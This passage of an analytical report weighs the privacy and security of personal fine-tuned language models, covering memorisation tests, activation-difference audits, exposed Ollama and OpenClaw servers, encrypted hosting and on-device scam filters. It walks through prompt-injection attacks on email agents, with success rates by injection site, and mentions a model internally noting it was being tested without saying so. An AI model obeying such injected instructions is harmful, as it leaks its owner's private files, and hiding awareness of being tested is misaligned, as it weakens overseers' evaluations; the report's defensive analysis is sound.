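Fine-tuned weights can also reveal the text used to train them. Models sometimes repeat pieces of their training text word for word, especially pieces that occur many times in it. An account number in the footer of 300 emails is therefore more likely to be repeated than a remark in one of them.

An 80-megabyte adapter is big enough to hold ten years of a person's email, which at 500 words a day comes to about 10 megabytes. It doesn't necessarily contain all of those emails, since training rewards predicting them well in general, but its size wouldn't prevent it. By contrast, the eight numbers that Sui and colleagues fit to each user can hold no more than a few words.

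Training an adapter instead of all the weights lowers the risk of memorisation but doesn't remove it. Training on the same text 50 times, as Salemi and Zamani did, makes memorisation more likely.

An owner can measure the risk by planting a false secret. Suppose she adds "My locker code is 482913" to the training text. There are a million possible six-digit codes. After training, a program calculates how probable the model finds each one and ranks them. The result is

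exposure = log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(rank of the planted code).

If the model has learned nothing about the planted code, the code will rank around 500,000th and its exposure will be about 1. If the code ranks first, its exposure is about 20, and anyone who types the beginning of the sentence will probably get the code. She can plant one code once and another 20 times to see how much repetition matters. Low exposure shows that those codes are hard to extract, but the model may still output a sentence she didn't test.

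If someone copies the model, its owner can't take back what it contains, which may include things friends told her in confidence. A thief who already has access to her computer would learn far more from the folder of emails next to the model. The model adds to the danger when it goes somewhere the folder doesn't, such as a rented server or a colleague's laptop, or when she deletes the emails and forgets that she trained the model on them.

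This is a particular problem for Raffel's plan, because clients who hired Colin for his model could look for his secrets by asking it many questions, without stealing the file. Colin would have to check its answers or leave private material out of the training.

### Comparing a model before and after training

Holding the weights also lets an owner examine them. The most useful method for fine-tuned models comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They compare activations, the numbers that each layer of a model computes while processing text. The method works like this:

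1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, which need have nothing to do with the training data.
2. At a layer in the middle of each model, record the activations for the first five tokens of each piece.
3. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences for each of the five positions. The random variation mostly cancels out, leaving whatever training changed everywhere.
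4. Put this average difference into a separate short prompt and see which words the model now finds likely. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, one of the top words was "Culinary".
5. Add an exaggerated version of the difference to the fine-tuned model while it answers unrelated questions. When the researchers asked a model trained on risky financial advice for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it started recommending high-growth stocks.

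The method works because the training examples all have something in common. A model trained only on text about cakes can predict that text slightly better if it always represents cakes internally, and it then does so even when processing text about football. Minder and colleagues consider this a form of overfitting.

An AI agent based on GPT-5 used the results to try to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. With the results and five questions to the models, it identified the general subject for 91% of them, compared with 39% without the results, even with 50 questions. It worked out detailed facts about the training for 30% of the models, compared with 1% without the results.

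So it is sometimes possible to tell what a model has learned, but the method may work badly for the people who need it most. The broad training that turns a model into a chatbot left few or no traces. When the researchers mixed training data with an equal amount of unrelated web text, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. Training on ten years of letters from one clinic would probably leave a clear trace, but training on emails on many subjects might leave hardly any.

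Replay makes it harder to read what a model has learned, because the general text that protects the model's other skills also weakens the trace left by fine-tuning. Part of that weakening may be a real improvement, because the model is no longer biased towards cakes in unrelated text. But Dubiński's experiments show that diluted bad data can leave a problem that standard tests don't detect. An owner who finds no trace can't be sure whether the model has improved or the problem is hidden.

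She also already knows that she trained the model on her emails, so she wants a tool to tell her about the side effects. The method found some side effects in models with emergent misalignment. The agent reliably detected the bad training data or odd behaviour in three of the six models from the activation differences alone, without being allowed to ask questions.

The method is more informative for someone who has copied the model but never seen the emails. Minder and colleagues found that exaggerating the differences produced text similar to the training data in format and general content. The original weights are public, so anyone with a copy of the trained model can make the comparison.

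### Tools for home-sized models, and how far they reach

Several research groups offer free tools for looking inside particular open-weight models. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 covers the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. It breaks their activity into recurring patterns, many of which have a recognisable meaning. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which shows the concepts a model is representing at its middle layers. They have published the code, and anyone can try the lens on Qwen3.6-27B in a web browser.

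The easiest kind of tool to use translates a model's internal activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe another's activations in words and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have contained the right information, but its words may not mean what a reader would take them to mean. Anthropic used the method when it checked Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The researchers have released trained versions for popular open models.

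These tools were built for the model's original weights. Fine-tuning changes some of the model's activity, and the tools may give wrong readings of new activity that they were not built on. The errors would presumably be worst where fine-tuning changed the most.

Professional researchers have become more modest about what such tools can do. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that his team at Anthropic had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but that a complete account had proven difficult. The team now concentrates on work that could help safety within about 18 months. It considers its tools that describe a network's activity in words promising, but not reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

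Cammarata is more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most single neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that researchers had misread the early evidence to the contrary. In a reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the work but notes that outsiders don't know whether it applies to companies' own models, whose designs are secret. If Cammarata is right, owners of open-weight models will benefit first, because they can inspect their models' neurons.

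Someone who understands each neuron may still not know what a model will do. A home user also has no research team, and an adapter can be too large for another AI to read for her. Willison, a programmer who writes about local models, got Qwen3.8-27B on his laptop to interpret another model's raw weights, written out as text. But an adapter with 40 million weights would fill well over 40 million tokens in this form, far more than such a model can take in at once.

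### One audit for everyone, or one for each owner?

Critics say that experts can audit one widely used model on behalf of everyone, but nobody can audit millions of personal ones. The cost argument is strong. Suppose a thorough audit costs $100,000. For one hosted model with 10 million users, that is one cent per user. Auditing 10 million personal models would cost $1 trillion, so it won't happen.

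Advocates can answer that owners share most of what is in their personal models. Ten million owners may all have started from the same Muse Glimmer, and experts can examine those weights once for everybody. Each owner then needs to check only what her own training changed. Minder's comparison uses five tokens from each of 10,000 texts, or 50,000 tokens per model, which even a home computer can process quickly. But the agent that interpreted the results was a hosted model, so an owner who wants privacy would have to use a weaker local one or study the words herself.

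Checking only what training changed isn't quite enough, because the changes can interact with the original model. Training might activate something harmful that experts missed when they approved the original model because it was inactive then. Still, checking only the changes greatly reduces the work.

A single audit of a hosted model also covers less than the critics think. The profile experiments show that the same weights produce more agreement with a user when given notes about her, so a test without those notes doesn't measure how the chatbot behaves with her. The company may also update the model soon after the audit. And users must trust the company about the result, since they can't examine the weights or choose someone else to do it. As Raffel complains, they mostly can't even read the model's reasoning.

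Owners can, in principle, do all of that. Visible reasoning is becoming less informative, at least in the most capable models. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. As models get better at this, access to their internal activity becomes more valuable, and with a hosted model only the company hosting it has that access.

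Anthropic has its models' weights and a team of specialists to inspect them, while most owners of a local model would have the weights but not know how to inspect them. For most people today, a hosted model from a company that takes audits seriously is probably better inspected than a local one. Holding the weights is most useful to people who don't trust the company or who can get an expert to help. A hospital or university could arrange that help for its staff much more easily than each of them could alone.

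### A check an owner could run

An owner can still catch a good deal without any expertise in neurons, by comparing the model's answers with her adapter on and off.

1. **Before training**, she writes about 60 questions. Some are requests the model should refuse. Others contain false claims it should correct, including a few that she believes or used to believe. The rest are ordinary tasks, such as translating a paragraph or explaining a letter.
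2. She gives some of these questions a second form that resembles her own files, for instance by setting them out as a reply to her sister. Dubiński's results suggest that problems may appear only in this form.
3. She plants a few false secrets in the training text.
4. **After training**, she asks every question five times with the adapter on and five times with it off. She mixes up the answers so that she doesn't know which model wrote which, and marks the bad ones.
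5. She tests the planted secrets, and runs Minder's comparison if she or a friend can manage the software.

Six hundred answers of 500 tokens each take about 100 minutes to generate at 50 tokens a second, and reading them would take her much longer. Anthropic's open-source tool Bloom automates tests of behaviour, but she would need a second model to judge the answers, because the personal model shouldn't mark its own.

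If the refusals have weakened, she can add examples of proper refusals and train again. If the model reveals a planted secret, she can remove the most repeated private details or make fewer passes over the text. If she can't find the cause of a problem, she can delete the adapter and go back to searching her files.

The check will miss rare problems. If the model misbehaves in a share *p* of its answers, the probability that *n* answers all look fine is

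(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the personal model gives 300 answers without a failure, she can be fairly confident that its failure rate on *questions like these* is below 1%. But if only 30 of those answers test whether it agrees with false claims, a model that wrongly agrees with her 2% of the time has about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of passing that part.

More questions help only if some of them trigger the bad behaviour. The model trained on poisoned fish recipes gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, so asking more of those would not have revealed the problem. She has to guess what might trigger it, which is hardest for the parts of her archive she has forgotten. Comparing answers with the adapter on and off also won't reveal any flaw that Meta trained into Muse Glimmer, because it would be there either way.

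The result of a check is valid only for the version tested. LOCAL, the program that trains an adapter while its owner uses it, made 34 updates in a single run. An owner who wants her model to keep learning, as Gwern proposes, would have to automate most of the check, or run it every few weeks and keep an older adapter to go back to.

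## Security tests of home installations and of encrypted hosting

A personal model can pass every test of its behaviour and still leak the kidney letter if strangers can reach the computer it runs on. Running a model at home keeps text away from AI companies, but the owner has to keep everyone else out, and internet scans have found thousands of owners who have not done so. Some companies now offer encrypted hosting, which uses confidential computing to prevent their own staff from seeing customers' text. For someone who mainly wants privacy, this is the strongest alternative to a machine at home.

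### Model servers open to the internet

Most programs that run local models work as small servers that answer requests, usually from a chat page on the same computer. Ollama, one of the most popular, normally accepts requests only from its own computer and doesn't require a password. An owner who wants to use her model from her phone can change one setting to let other devices connect, but everyone on her home network can then use the model too. Her router will usually still block connections from outside. If she also opens the router to those connections, or runs Ollama on a rented server, anyone on the internet can use the model.

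Researchers look for language model servers with search engines like FOFA and Shodan, which contact huge numbers of internet addresses and record the responses. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, searched FOFA for the typical port numbers and page titles of 15 programs. They found 320,102 services, including 155,423 copies of Ollama. When they sent requests to a sample, 309 of 384 Ollama servers answered without a password, as did 36 of 353 servers running llama.cpp and 2 of 381 running Open WebUI, a chat page that normally requires a login. Default settings probably account for much of this difference.

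Nobody knows how many Ollama servers are open today. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm Rapid7 examined 7,675 of them on 10 November 2026. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) estimates that about 300,000 were open in May. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 over 293 days of scanning, but 36% of those appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Home internet addresses often change, so a count over many days can include the same computer several times.

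According to insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, the same Shodan search found 1,139 open Ollama servers in September 2025 and over 25,000 in April 2026, partly because Shodan had become better at recognising them.

Many of these machines aren't in homes. SentinelLABS places about a third on the networks of large cloud companies and another third on telephone and home internet networks. The scans also don't measure what share of home users are exposed, because they don't detect machines that are properly closed to the internet. As an illustration with an invented figure, if five million people ran Ollama, the 7,675 servers Rapid7 found would be about one in 650, and the share would be smaller without the servers run by companies.

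### What strangers do when they get in

Cornelißen reports that 54.8% of the servers Rapid7 examined had unfamiliar entries in their list of models, left by visitors who had downloaded or created a model there. On 1,817 servers, somebody had loaded a model directly from a bare internet address. This shows that strangers used the servers, but not that they read anyone's chats.

For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) set up four decoys that imitated Ollama but had no model behind them. Two were in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and two on a university network. Over 84 days, the decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses, or about 870 requests per decoy per day.

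Almost 80% of the requests were only for the server's list of models or its software version. Another 3,983 were attempts to change the models, mostly by downloading new ones. In 29 cases the visitor tried to create a model with the name of a well-known one, which could trick the owner into using it. Other visitors tried to insert instructions that would make the model output requests for bitcoin to its user, and 138 prompts were attempts to make it repeat earlier messages. The decoys weren't on home connections, so a home server might attract fewer visitors or different ones.

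An open server can also expose chats through an ordinary programming mistake. Cyera found a flaw that let anyone who could reach an unpatched Ollama server read parts of its memory, including users' messages and passwords for other services. Ollama has released a fix, but the server's owner has to install it, whereas users of a hosted service don't have to do anything when the service fixes such a flaw.

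Closing the router doesn't prevent every attack, because the owner's web browser runs inside the home network. In August 2026 the security firm Oasis disclosed a flaw in NemoClaw, Nvidia's software for setting up the assistant program OpenClaw. Cross (2026) explains in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* that if the owner visited a malicious web page, an attacker could rewrite the template that Ollama wraps around every conversation. Hidden instructions in the template would then affect all later chats. According to ClawBeat's *Finding Nemo(Claw)* (2026), Nvidia had fixed the problem for Mac and Linux but not yet for Windows. After an attack, the owner would also have to restore the template, because the software update doesn't remove the attacker's changes.

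### Tampered files, add-ons and usage data

A downloaded model can itself be harmful. In 2024 the security firm JFrog reported finding about 100 models on Hugging Face that could run harmful code when someone loaded them. Most used an older format that can contain programs as well as numbers. Newer formats store mainly numbers and are safer, although the Ollama flaw involved a malformed file in one of these formats.

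The owner can compare a model file's digital fingerprint with the one its publisher lists. A match shows that she has the publisher's file, but not whether the publisher trained something harmful into it. So she might prefer a file from Meta to a smaller, faster version from someone she has never heard of.

OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, carry a similar risk. They combine instructions with small programs. *VeriGrey* (2026) notes that anyone with an account on GitHub, a site for sharing code, can publish a skill, and that an agent can add skills to itself. In early 2026 the firm Koi Security examined 2,857 skills in OpenClaw's public collection and judged 341 of them (about 12%) malicious. People may have installed the malicious ones less often than the others, so their share of installed skills could be lower.

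Ordinary programs can also send data out. Ganglani (2026), in *Local LLM Privacy Risk*, recorded Ollama's network traffic and identified usage reporting by apps connected to it as one of the main ways a local set-up can leak data. Usage reports needn't contain chats, but they can reveal when someone uses a model and which one.

A more serious mistake is to choose a model that isn't local. Elzer and colleagues point out that Ollama can also pass requests to models in a data centre. The owner can check for this by disconnecting from the internet and asking another question.

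### Why an agent with a local model can still leak

Suppose the woman connects a local model to OpenClaw and asks it every morning to summarise her email. One day a stranger's email includes a sentence telling AI assistants to send him any hospital letters they can find.

1. OpenClaw puts the email into the model's input along with her request.
2. The model receives both as text and may wrongly treat the stranger's sentence as an instruction. This is prompt injection.
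3. The model's output tells OpenClaw to find the letters and send them.
4. OpenClaw sends them from her email account.

The stranger has the letters, even though no AI company has seen them. Running the model at home protects the text she gives it, but doesn't control what the agent does with her files afterwards.

A rule of thumb called the Rule of Two, described in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), is that an agent should have at most two of these three:

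- input from people the user doesn't trust;
- access to sensitive files or systems;
- the power to change things outside itself, for instance by sending a message.

OpenClaw has all three by design. The woman could remove one by letting it read her mail and draft replies but not send them. She would also have to restrict its access to the web, because even a request for a web page can carry private text in the address.

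In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) report the most realistic test of such attacks. They installed OpenClaw on a rented machine with working test accounts for email and chat, planted private files, and gave the agent a small cryptocurrency wallet. They then hid harmful instructions where the agent would look, telling it, for example, to forward a summary of the inbox, turn off the firewall or transfer money. They ran 169 tests on each of five models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent achieved the attacker's aim.

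| Where the instruction was | Tests per model | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% (all five models) | 100% (all five models) |
| Email | 50 | 2% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 20% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| File on the computer | 50 | 0% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 50% (GLM-5) |
| Public web post | 50 | 0% (four models) | 20% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Code from a public site | 4 | 50% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 100% (the other four) |

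Group chats were so dangerous because OpenClaw labelled messages from anyone in the group as if they came from the user. This was a fault in OpenClaw rather than in the models. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, also found that the surrounding software matters. With the same model, Kimi K2.5, attempts to spread to other computers succeeded 8% of the time in OpenClaw and 67% in a variant called KimiClaw.

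The email results look better, but an attacker can send many emails. If each of 50 different emails had an independent 2% chance of working, the probability that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. None of the five models would fit on a home computer, and newer models may resist attacks better. The two open-weight models did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on email, so published weights aren't a weakness in themselves. It is unknown how a 27-billion-parameter model would do, or whether a model trained to be its owner would recognise a stranger's instructions, as Gwern says it would.

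Zhao and colleagues also tested a defence. One part searched incoming text for suspicious instructions, and another checked each action against fixed rules before OpenClaw carried it out. No attack then succeeded with GPT-5.3-Codex, the only model they retested, and the rules interrupted 9 of 899 actions during ordinary tasks. They wrote the rules with these attacks in mind, so different attacks might get past them. Still, such rules don't depend on how capable the model is, and a home user could run them too.

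Users are already reporting problems of this sort. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) draws on more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw, 162 of which concerned security, and on 180 complaints in OpenClaw's public list of faults. The recurring problem was that OpenClaw trusted input or granted access where it shouldn't have. These numbers reflect the problems people notice and don't measure how many people have lost data.

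### Stealing an assistant or a personal model

Many owners also left OpenClaw's control page reachable from the internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that the number of visible installations rose from about 1,000 to 21,639 in less than a week in January 2026. Most still required a secret code for access. SecurityScorecard later counted 40,214 installations and considered 63% vulnerable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*.

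A criminal offered to sell access to a chief executive's computer and advertised the OpenClaw assistant on it as a selling point. The buyer would get all the executive's conversations with the assistant, his company's database, and what he had told the assistant about his family and finances. OpenClaw had stored all this in unencrypted text files, according to a VentureBeat article reposted by Claw Times. The executive was still using the assistant, so the buyer could have kept reading new conversations.

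A thief could take a personal model in the same way. Ollama can upload models to other servers, so a stranger who reaches an open Ollama server may be able to copy its models. An 80-megabyte adapter would take about half a minute to upload over a home connection of 20 megabits a second. If Colin sold access to his model, as Raffel proposes, the thief could start selling access to the copy the same day.

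Disk encryption protects the adapter if someone steals the computer while it is switched off. It doesn't protect it from malware while Colin is working, because the computer has to decrypt the model to use it.

### How encrypted hosting works

An ordinary host has to decrypt text to process it, so its staff can access the text in the computer's memory. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that confidential computing also protects text in memory.

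The kidney letter would go through these steps:

1. The server starts the model inside a protected area. The processor encrypts that area's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so the operating system and the host's administrators see only scrambled data. Recent Nvidia data-centre cards have a similar protected mode.
2. The chip calculates a fingerprint, *h*, of the software in the protected area. Changing even one line of the software produces a different fingerprint.
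3. The woman's device sends a random number, *n*. The protected area creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private one and sends out the public one, *p*.
4. The chip signs *h*, *n* and *p* together, using a secret signing key that the chip's maker can vouch for. This signed statement is the attestation.
5. Her device checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that *n* is the number it just sent, and that *h* matches software the host has published. If any check fails, it sends nothing.
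6. Her device uses *p* to set up encryption that only the protected area can undo, and sends the letter. The answer comes back encrypted as well.

If the host secretly added a line that saved every chat, *h* would change and the check would fail. The random number stops the host from replaying an old attestation. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) uses a procedure much like this to connect a local program with a model on a protected Nvidia H100.

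The fingerprint identifies the software but doesn't show that it is harmless. To check that, somebody has to read the published code, build it and confirm that the result has the same fingerprint. The woman won't do this herself, so she relies on outside experts, much as users of a hosted model rely on auditors. She also relies on the app that checks the fingerprint. If the app is a web page supplied by the host, the host could later send her a version that skips the check.

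### Training a model the host can't read

Drago and Laine's company, Workshop Labs, applied confidential computing to the training of personal models. Its system, Silo, fine-tunes and runs large open-weight models on protected servers. The company reported that the protection slowed the work by less than 10%, with a two-hour training run taking 11 minutes longer.

Tinfoil (2026), which supplies the protected servers, writes that customers' devices check fingerprints against a public log that the firm doesn't run. Tinfoil also supports protected areas that span several graphics cards, which very large models need.

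These results weaken the privacy case for training at home. With Silo, a person could train a much better model than her computer can run, without showing her emails to the host. The 9% slowdown is also far smaller than the savings a data centre gets from serving many people at once, although giving each customer a separate model makes some of that sharing harder.

However, the figures for the training slowdown come from Workshop Labs' own measurements, and they don't show whether the protection works. An outside audit was still pending when Workshop Labs published them.

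Larger companies have built similar systems for their own products.

| System | Hardware | What people use it for | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute (2024) | Apple's own chips | Apple Intelligence requests that are too big for the device | Apple publishes its server software for researchers to inspect |
| Meta's Private Processing (2025) | AMD and Nvidia chips | Summaries and writing help in WhatsApp | Another company keeps a public record of software fingerprints |
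| Google's Private AI Compute (2025) | Google's own AI chips | Some AI features on Pixel phones | The security firm NCC Group reviewed it |
| Silo (2026) | Nvidia chips | Training and running large open-weight models | Tinfoil's customers can check a public log; audit pending at launch |

Apple, Google and Meta also send requests through another company's relay, so that the servers running the model don't see the user's internet address. But users can't train their own model on these systems and take it elsewhere, so the systems solve the privacy problem without giving users any control.

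TikTok has released software for encrypted hosting that others can run on their own servers. Its developers, Sun and Guzzo, want users to be able to verify that not even the provider can see who they are or what they sent (*Private AI*, 2026). A university could run such a system for its staff, who would have to trust the university only to buy genuine chips and guard the building.

### Attacks on the protected hardware

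Guarding the building matters because someone with physical access to the server may be able to defeat the protection. Academic teams demonstrated four such attacks in 2024 and 2025, called BadRAM, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail.

| Attack | Protection it defeated | Access the attacker needed | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD's | Usually brief access to a memory module; with some modules, only administrator rights | About $10 |
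| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel's and AMD's, with an older type of memory | Brief access to install a small circuit board | About $50 |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel's, with an older type of memory | Access to the server's memory connections | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel's and AMD's, with current memory; indirectly Nvidia's | Access to the memory connections, plus administrator rights | Under $1,000 |

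AMD released updates against BadRAM. Intel and AMD say they don't design these products to withstand physical attacks of the other kind.

An intruder is unlikely to get into a guarded data centre to attach a circuit board to a server, but the host already has access to its own servers, and confidential computing is supposed to keep the host out. In the worst case, the host could extract a chip's signing key and use it to sign false attestations for an unprotected server, which the user's device would accept. TEE.fail used stolen keys to make unprotected AI work appear to be running in Nvidia's protected mode.

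Encrypted hosting still makes snooping much harder. At an ordinary chatbot company, authorised staff can open a chat through normal software. To read one, a host with protected servers would have to tamper with the hardware, and some of its employees would know. Companies could reduce the remaining risk by letting independent inspectors seal and check the servers, which is close to what Gwern wants from his tamper-proof boxes.

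### What encryption leaves to the provider

A provider that can't read the woman's letter can still raise its prices, close her account, retire the model or go out of business. Even if she can download an adapter she trained there, she needs another host with the same base model, unless the model is small enough to run on her own computer.

A provider of encrypted hosting still knows who its customers are and roughly how much each of them uses the service. Encryption also doesn't hide the size and timing of messages. In November 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that someone watching encrypted traffic to a chatbot could often tell whether a conversation was about a particular topic. Providers can pad or delay messages to make this harder, while a model that runs entirely at home produces no such traffic.

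For privacy alone, encrypted hosting is probably better than a home machine for someone who won't maintain one. Someone who keeps their computer secure has less to gain from encrypted hosting, and at home they don't have to trust a host with the hardware. In the comparison below, the well-kept machine has an encrypted disk and current software, accepts requests only from itself, and runs an agent that needs approval before sending anything. The neglected machine can be reached from the internet without a password, and its agent acts without approval.

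| Who might read the letter? | Ordinary hosting | Encrypted hosting | Well-kept home machine | Neglected home machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's staff | Yes, under the provider's rules | Only by defeating the hardware or exploiting a flaw in the software | No provider | No provider, unless she chose a hosted model by mistake |
| A stranger on the internet | After a breach or with her password | With her password, or through a flaw in the protected software | Through malware or an unknown flaw | Yes, perhaps without a password |
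| Someone holding her unlocked device | Yes, if she is logged in | Yes, if she is logged in | Yes | Yes |
| A thief with her switched-off computer | Only copies she saved on an unencrypted disk | Only copies she saved on an unencrypted disk | No, unless he has her password | Yes |
| Police or a court | From the provider or from her | Mostly from her | From her | From her |
| The sender of a malicious email, if an agent reads her mail | Yes, if the agent can send data | Yes, if the agent can send data | Only if she approves the message | Yes |

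## Field data on spam, scams and misuse

Scam messages can reach people whether their model runs at home or on an encrypted server. Personal models could reduce spam only by filtering it better than existing filters do or by causing people to send less. Filters that run on people's own devices already catch many scams without personal training. Spammers can run local models too, so there is little reason to expect them to send less.

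### Filters on phones and in browsers

Google's Scam Detection monitors calls on Pixel phones and warns the owner if the caller talks like a fraudster. On newer phones it uses Gemini Nano, a small language model, and Google's *Use Scam Detection* says the conversation never leaves the phone. A similar filter checks text messages in more than 20 countries, according to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*. On the latest phones in three of those countries, it also looks for scams that develop slowly, such as an online romance that leads to a fake investment. Google doesn't give error rates on these pages, and says only that the call warnings are "not 100% accurate".

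PhoneArena's *Android vs. iOS* reports on a survey of 5,000 phone users by Google and the polling firm YouGov. Android users were 58% more likely than iPhone users to report no scam texts in the previous week. But Google has an interest in the result, and Android also blocks spam in other ways, so the survey is weak evidence about the on-device model.

South Korean phone companies have published more data. KT's filter turns a call into text on the phone, and a small language model looks for statements typical of financial fraud, according to Mobile World Live's *KT trials voice phishing detection*. Commsrisk, a telecoms news site, reports that the filter was 90.3% accurate in 1,528 cases that KT could verify. Asia Business Daily reports that some of the false alarms came on ordinary calls about bills and payments, which is understandable because real and fake debt collectors say many of the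 same things.

KT estimates that the filter prevented losses of about 16 billion won. It used the government's average loss of 41 million won per victim, which implies about 390 people. KT seems to assume that all of them would have lost the average amount without a warning, but some would surely have hung up anyway.

LG Uplus, another Korean company, trained a compact model on records of real phone scams with the personal details removed. GSMA's *Case Study Real time On device Vishing Detection and Anti DeepVoice Protection* (2025) gives the model's accuracy as 95%. It also records a drop of about 65% in customers' spam reports within five months of a February 2025 upgrade to the company's separate spam-blocking service. Both figures come from the company, but the drop in spam reports is closer to what customers care about.

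### Why half the warnings can be wrong

Suppose the woman receives 1,000 messages, 20 of which are scams. Her filter catches 95% of scams and wrongly flags 2% of genuine messages. It catches 0.95 × 20 = 19 scams but flags 0.02 × 980 ≈ 20 genuine messages, so about half of its warnings are false, even though both error rates sound low.

A single accuracy figure can hide this problem. A filter that never gave a warning would classify 980 of the 1,000 messages correctly, so it would be 98% accurate but catch no scams. To judge KT's or LG Uplus's filter, a customer would need to know both how many scams it misses and how many genuine calls it flags.

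The result also depends on how common scams are and which messages the filter checks:

| Messages | Scams caught | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 scams in 1,000 | 19 | about 20 | 49% |
| 1 scam in 1,000 | about 1 | about 20 | 5% |
| 20 scams in 1,000, and the filter skips 700 genuine messages from saved contacts | 19 | about 6 | 77% |

If only one warning in twenty is right, most people will soon ignore them all. Skipping calls with saved contacts helps a lot. Google never uses its call filter on these calls. SK Telecom's filter skips contacts and registered business numbers, according to Asia Business Daily's *A.Dot Adds AI Voice Phishing Detection Feature... Immediate Alerts for Suspicious Calls*.

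An address book is personal data, so these filters are already slightly personal, but nobody has to train a model to use one.

### What could personal training add?

Gwern writes that his great-aunt deliberately kept her voicemail full because she no longer trusted herself to spot phone scams. Her daughter now screened her calls. Gwern wants everyone to have a personal model that does this screening. Unlike a general filter, the daughter knows who the family's friends are and what they usually want.

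Personal training could help most when a scammer takes over a friend's account. A filter that doesn't check messages from contacts will let the scam through. A model trained on years of messages from that friend might flag it because he never writes like this, or never asks for money. But the scammer could also imitate the friend's style, and a general model that searched the user's old messages might detect the same differences. None of the companies' figures above come from a personally trained filter, so they don't show whether personal training would help.

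A filter that sees only one person's messages also has a disadvantage, because scams are easier to recognise in bulk. The Edge browser uses a local vision model to spot web pages that fill the screen with fake warnings. Microsoft's *Protecting more Edge users with expanded Scareware blocker availability and real-time protection* (2025) says the model catches new scams hours or days before they appear on shared blocklists. In the trial version, each user report protected about 50 other people on average.

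In one scam, criminals posed as the police and demanded payment to unlock people's computers. By the time the first user reported it, 30% of the people it targeted had seen it. When the scam returned on a new site, Microsoft had sped up its system and blocked the scam for everyone after it had reached 5% of its targets. Microsoft has since added an option that lets the browser report a suspicious page immediately, without a screenshot.

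A local model can protect its owner without sending anything to a company, but she benefits if other people's models share what they find. An owner who refuses to share anything still benefits from other people's reports. Sharing only the address of a scam page would reveal little about her.

Personal training might also make spam filters harder to evade. A scammer can download a popular open-weight filter and rewrite a message until it gets through. This is harder when each owner's filter has different weights, though a message that gets past the shared base model will probably get past many of the personal versions too.

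An owner's instructions can also make a good model a bad filter. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tests AI agents that handle email and finds that some missed more than 97% of phishing messages, which try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. People in simulations fall for roughly 9% to 20%. The 97% is a worst case, because the researchers searched for instructions that would make the agents fail. But the instructions were valid, and a home user who writes her own could make a milder version of the same mistake. A scam can also contain prompt injection aimed at the filter.

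Small filters can do very well in the laboratory. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) describes an earlier filter trained only on older phishing and ordinary email. On 333 AI-written phishing emails, it scored 91% on F1, a measure that counts both missed scams and false alarms. A real university's filter did far worse against personalised phishing.

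### How much spam does AI write?

The best estimate of how many malicious emails AI writes comes from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda, which supplied malicious emails it had detected between 2022 and 2025. No test can reliably show whether AI wrote a particular email, so the researchers first ran their detectors on emails from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which people had almost certainly written. They measured how often the detectors wrongly classified these emails as AI-written, then ran the detectors on later emails.

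By April 2025, AI was writing 51% of spam, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). The share was about 14% for emails that impersonate a boss or supplier to get a company to send money. The lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers mostly use AI to fix typos and grammar, and haven't changed their strategies.

The AI-written share of spam can reach 51% without any increase in the total amount, for example if spammers use a model to correct the spelling in emails they would have sent anyway. The estimate also doesn't show whether spammers used hosted or local models, which is the distinction that matters for this report.

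Some evidence suggests that scams are increasing. According to *Online Scam Volumes Double to Overtake Phishing* (Muncaster, 2026), the number of online scams detected by the internet company Akamai doubled between July 2025 and June 2026. Akamai detected more than six million in the second quarter of 2026. The company sells security products, and some of the increase could come from better detection. The totals don't show how much of the increase is due to AI.

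### Do people fall for AI-written phishing?

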